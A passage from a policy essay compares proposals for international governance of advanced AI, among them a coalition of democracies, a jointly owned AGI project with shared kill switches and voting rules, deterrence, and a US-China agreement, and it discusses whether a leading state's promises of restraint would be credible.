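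Patell and Guest give several reasons why private ownership may matter less than it seems. The government can buy what it wants, as it began doing in 2025 with awards worth up to 200 million dollars to four AI companies, and it may grow closer to them as the stakes rise. Foreign governments may also assume a close connection where none exists. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. A promise of restraint from the White House that did not bind the companies would do little to reassure foreign governments.

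The companies could also become dangerous themselves. Amodei, who runs one, compares their possible future power with that of the East India Company. He thinks neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and he wants each to check the other. Such a check inside the United States might stop a reckless president or company executive, but it would protect people abroad only if the government or the companies had a reason to defend them.

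### Four proposals for sharing control

Several writers have proposed arrangements for a world with much more powerful AI. Amodei has described a coalition of democracies twice, first in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Forethought wants several governments to jointly own one AGI project. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China jointly stop the most dangerous AI development. (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) Comparing any of these proposals to the postwar order is an inference.

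| Proposal | Who is inside | What binds the leader | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Democracies first, then others that meet the coalition's standards | Safeguards within each member state; no joint vote | AI benefits for some developing countries; no advanced chips for adversaries |
| Forethought | Nine founders, then countries and large companies that buy shares | Votes on major decisions, shared kill switches, divided model weights | Equity, paid access and a promise to respect sovereignty, if in good standing |
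| Hendrycks and colleagues | No formal club | Rivals' power to sabotage its projects | A share of benefits that states would negotiate later |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | The United States and China, then states with power or special leverage | Verification, including each side's own checks on the other | Limits on dangerous AI, with little say over them |

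Amodei's 2024 version, which he called an "entente" strategy, was blunter about power. Democracies would secure the chip supply, slow their adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering AI's benefits to a widening group of countries in return for support. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Anyone who thinks the end of Soviet power loosened the limits on American conduct has reason to be uneasy about that model.

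The June 2026 version gives more detail on how members should behave. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards, such as court and legislative oversight of autonomous weapons. Nigeria might meet those conditions and the Emirates, as they are now, would not, whereas Pax Silica includes the Emirates and leaves out Nigeria. Members would share chips and defend one another with AI. But each would keep full authority over its own affairs, and the essay describes no council in which the Netherlands could object to an American decision. The essay's rules on force also protect citizens more than foreigners. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons at home but accepts that there is a legitimate case for using them against foreign adversaries.

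Critics have attacked the coalition on several grounds. The Decoder criticized it in an article titled *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests. He thinks that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the winner of the race would lose too. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, objects to the test of membership, arguing that whether a country is autocratic matters mainly to its own people and that others should ask whether it is aggressive abroad. The leader would have to pass that test as well, and the American raid on Caracas in January 2026 would count against it.

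Ryan (2026) makes the most practical objection in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute. A pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, and inspectors from a closed club would have no access to the countries they most needed to check. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many have weak hospitals and poor cyber defences. Ryan wants the states most exposed to these risks to help set the standards, and points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both rivals and friends joined.

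The nuclear precedent is less favourable to outsiders than this suggests. The treaty has nearly universal membership, but it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and required the rest to do without. Ryan also wants the UN General Assembly to start the process, and poorer countries learned in the 1970s that a majority there could not make a powerful state comply. Still, his point about inspection holds whatever one thinks of the UN, because a coalition that wants to know what is happening in Chinese data centres will need China's agreement.

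The proposed superintelligence agreement starts from that need. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, because they matter most and a small group can act faster. Other states could join if they had significant power or special leverage over AI, a test that might admit the Netherlands but would not obviously admit Britain. This would be an international order in Mearsheimer's sense, closer to Cold War arms control than to NATO. It would bring the leader's main rival into the circle and leave most of its longstanding allies off the council.

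### How much a multinational project would bind the United States

Forethought has the most detailed plan for how other countries might hold the leader to its word, though it offers the plan tentatively and expects many details to be wrong. The plan's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All except South Korea belonged to the postwar club by 1955. Forethought concedes that the list is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It leaves out Taiwan, despite Taiwan's chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later.

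The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone, which it could not do at the IMF. Forethought accepts this because it wants Washington to handle daily management and other countries to have real influence over a few major decisions. Those decisions, such as when to release a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

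Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four of America's eight partners could block a major decision. The four chip countries could do so on their own, and the five English-speaking founders would need at least one of them to pass one. Requiring two-thirds of the founders is a stronger check than voting by shares, because the eight partners hold only 15 per cent of the equity. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought all of the 23 per cent on offer to later investors and the votes on those shares lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, just over the two-thirds it would need.

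The plan adds physical checks in case Washington breaks the rules. Half the computing power would be in other founders' territory, and the leaders of all nine founders would have kill switches for the data centres. If engineers can make it work, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and nobody could use the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. NATO never gave Luxembourg comparable control over American forces. An American president would find these checks the hardest part of the plan to accept, and Washington would have to accept them while it was ahead in AI.

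Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members and did not train very large models without permission. Ten per cent of the equity would go to these countries, half of it in equal shares and half by population. If every country qualified, Nigeria would get a little under 0.2 per cent of the total equity. It could also buy access to some models, and would get a fair share of newly valuable resources and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Amodei's June essay contains no comparable promise.

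But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, and a country that lost that standing would lose all AI-related trade. Restoring it would count as a major decision, so the United States could block the vote if it disliked the country, and Nigeria's 0.2 per cent share would not help it much. Nigeria would have a better promise of sovereignty than Guatemala had in 1954, because several governments would have made it together. Some of them could object if Washington broke it, although Britain and France abstained in Guatemala's case.

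### Promises before and after the lead

The best argument for starting with a narrow club is that a wide one may never form. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses the example of the organisation that built the first global satellite network. The United States held about 61 per cent of Intelsat when it began in 1964, under an agreement that everyone understood to be temporary. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. Other countries had gained bargaining power as they used the satellites more.

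Forethought's proposed AGI project would also start with an interim treaty. Members would agree permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. This timetable copies Intelsat's, but the politics might differ. By 1973 America's partners had become more important to Intelsat's network. Five years after AGI, they might be much less important to the United States, and countries that had not joined would be in an even weaker position.

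Patell and Guest explain why a promise may fail at that point. Suppose a leader would gain G by using AI to crush another state and lose C in trade or reputation by breaking its word. It has reason to keep the promise only while C is larger than G. A decisive lead raises G and lowers C, because other countries have fewer ways to punish it. Spending a sum S today to look trustworthy does not change this, because S is gone whether the leader later keeps its word (−S) or breaks it (G − C − S). An aggressive government could therefore pay S, wait for its lead and attack anyway.

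Sincere leaders may also fail to keep their word, because voters may replace them and power may change what they want. Patell and Guest think that deposits a country would forfeit by breaking its word could work better than money already spent, since they raise C directly. Nobody knows whether a deposit could be large enough. Technical limits on the AI would be stronger if they worked, but other states would have to check that no secret system existed and that no model helped build a less restrained successor. The United States would have to agree to these inspections while it still needed something from the states inspecting it.

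They are more hopeful about cases where the lead is uncertain. A rival that doubts AI can deliver total superiority, or expects to catch up in a few years, needs less reassurance to refrain from a preventive war, so several partial measures together might be enough. This argument gives Washington a reason to reassure China, which could start such a war, but not Nigeria, which could not.

One of the easier proposals to carry out would cover both Nigeria and China. Developers publish specifications for how their models should behave, and the United States could have them add respect for other countries' sovereignty, which it has already promised in the UN Charter. Training does not yet make models follow such rules reliably, and a later government could order the clause removed. But a clause requiring models to refuse to help overthrow a foreign government would not need a list of allies, so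 it could cover Nigeria as easily as China.
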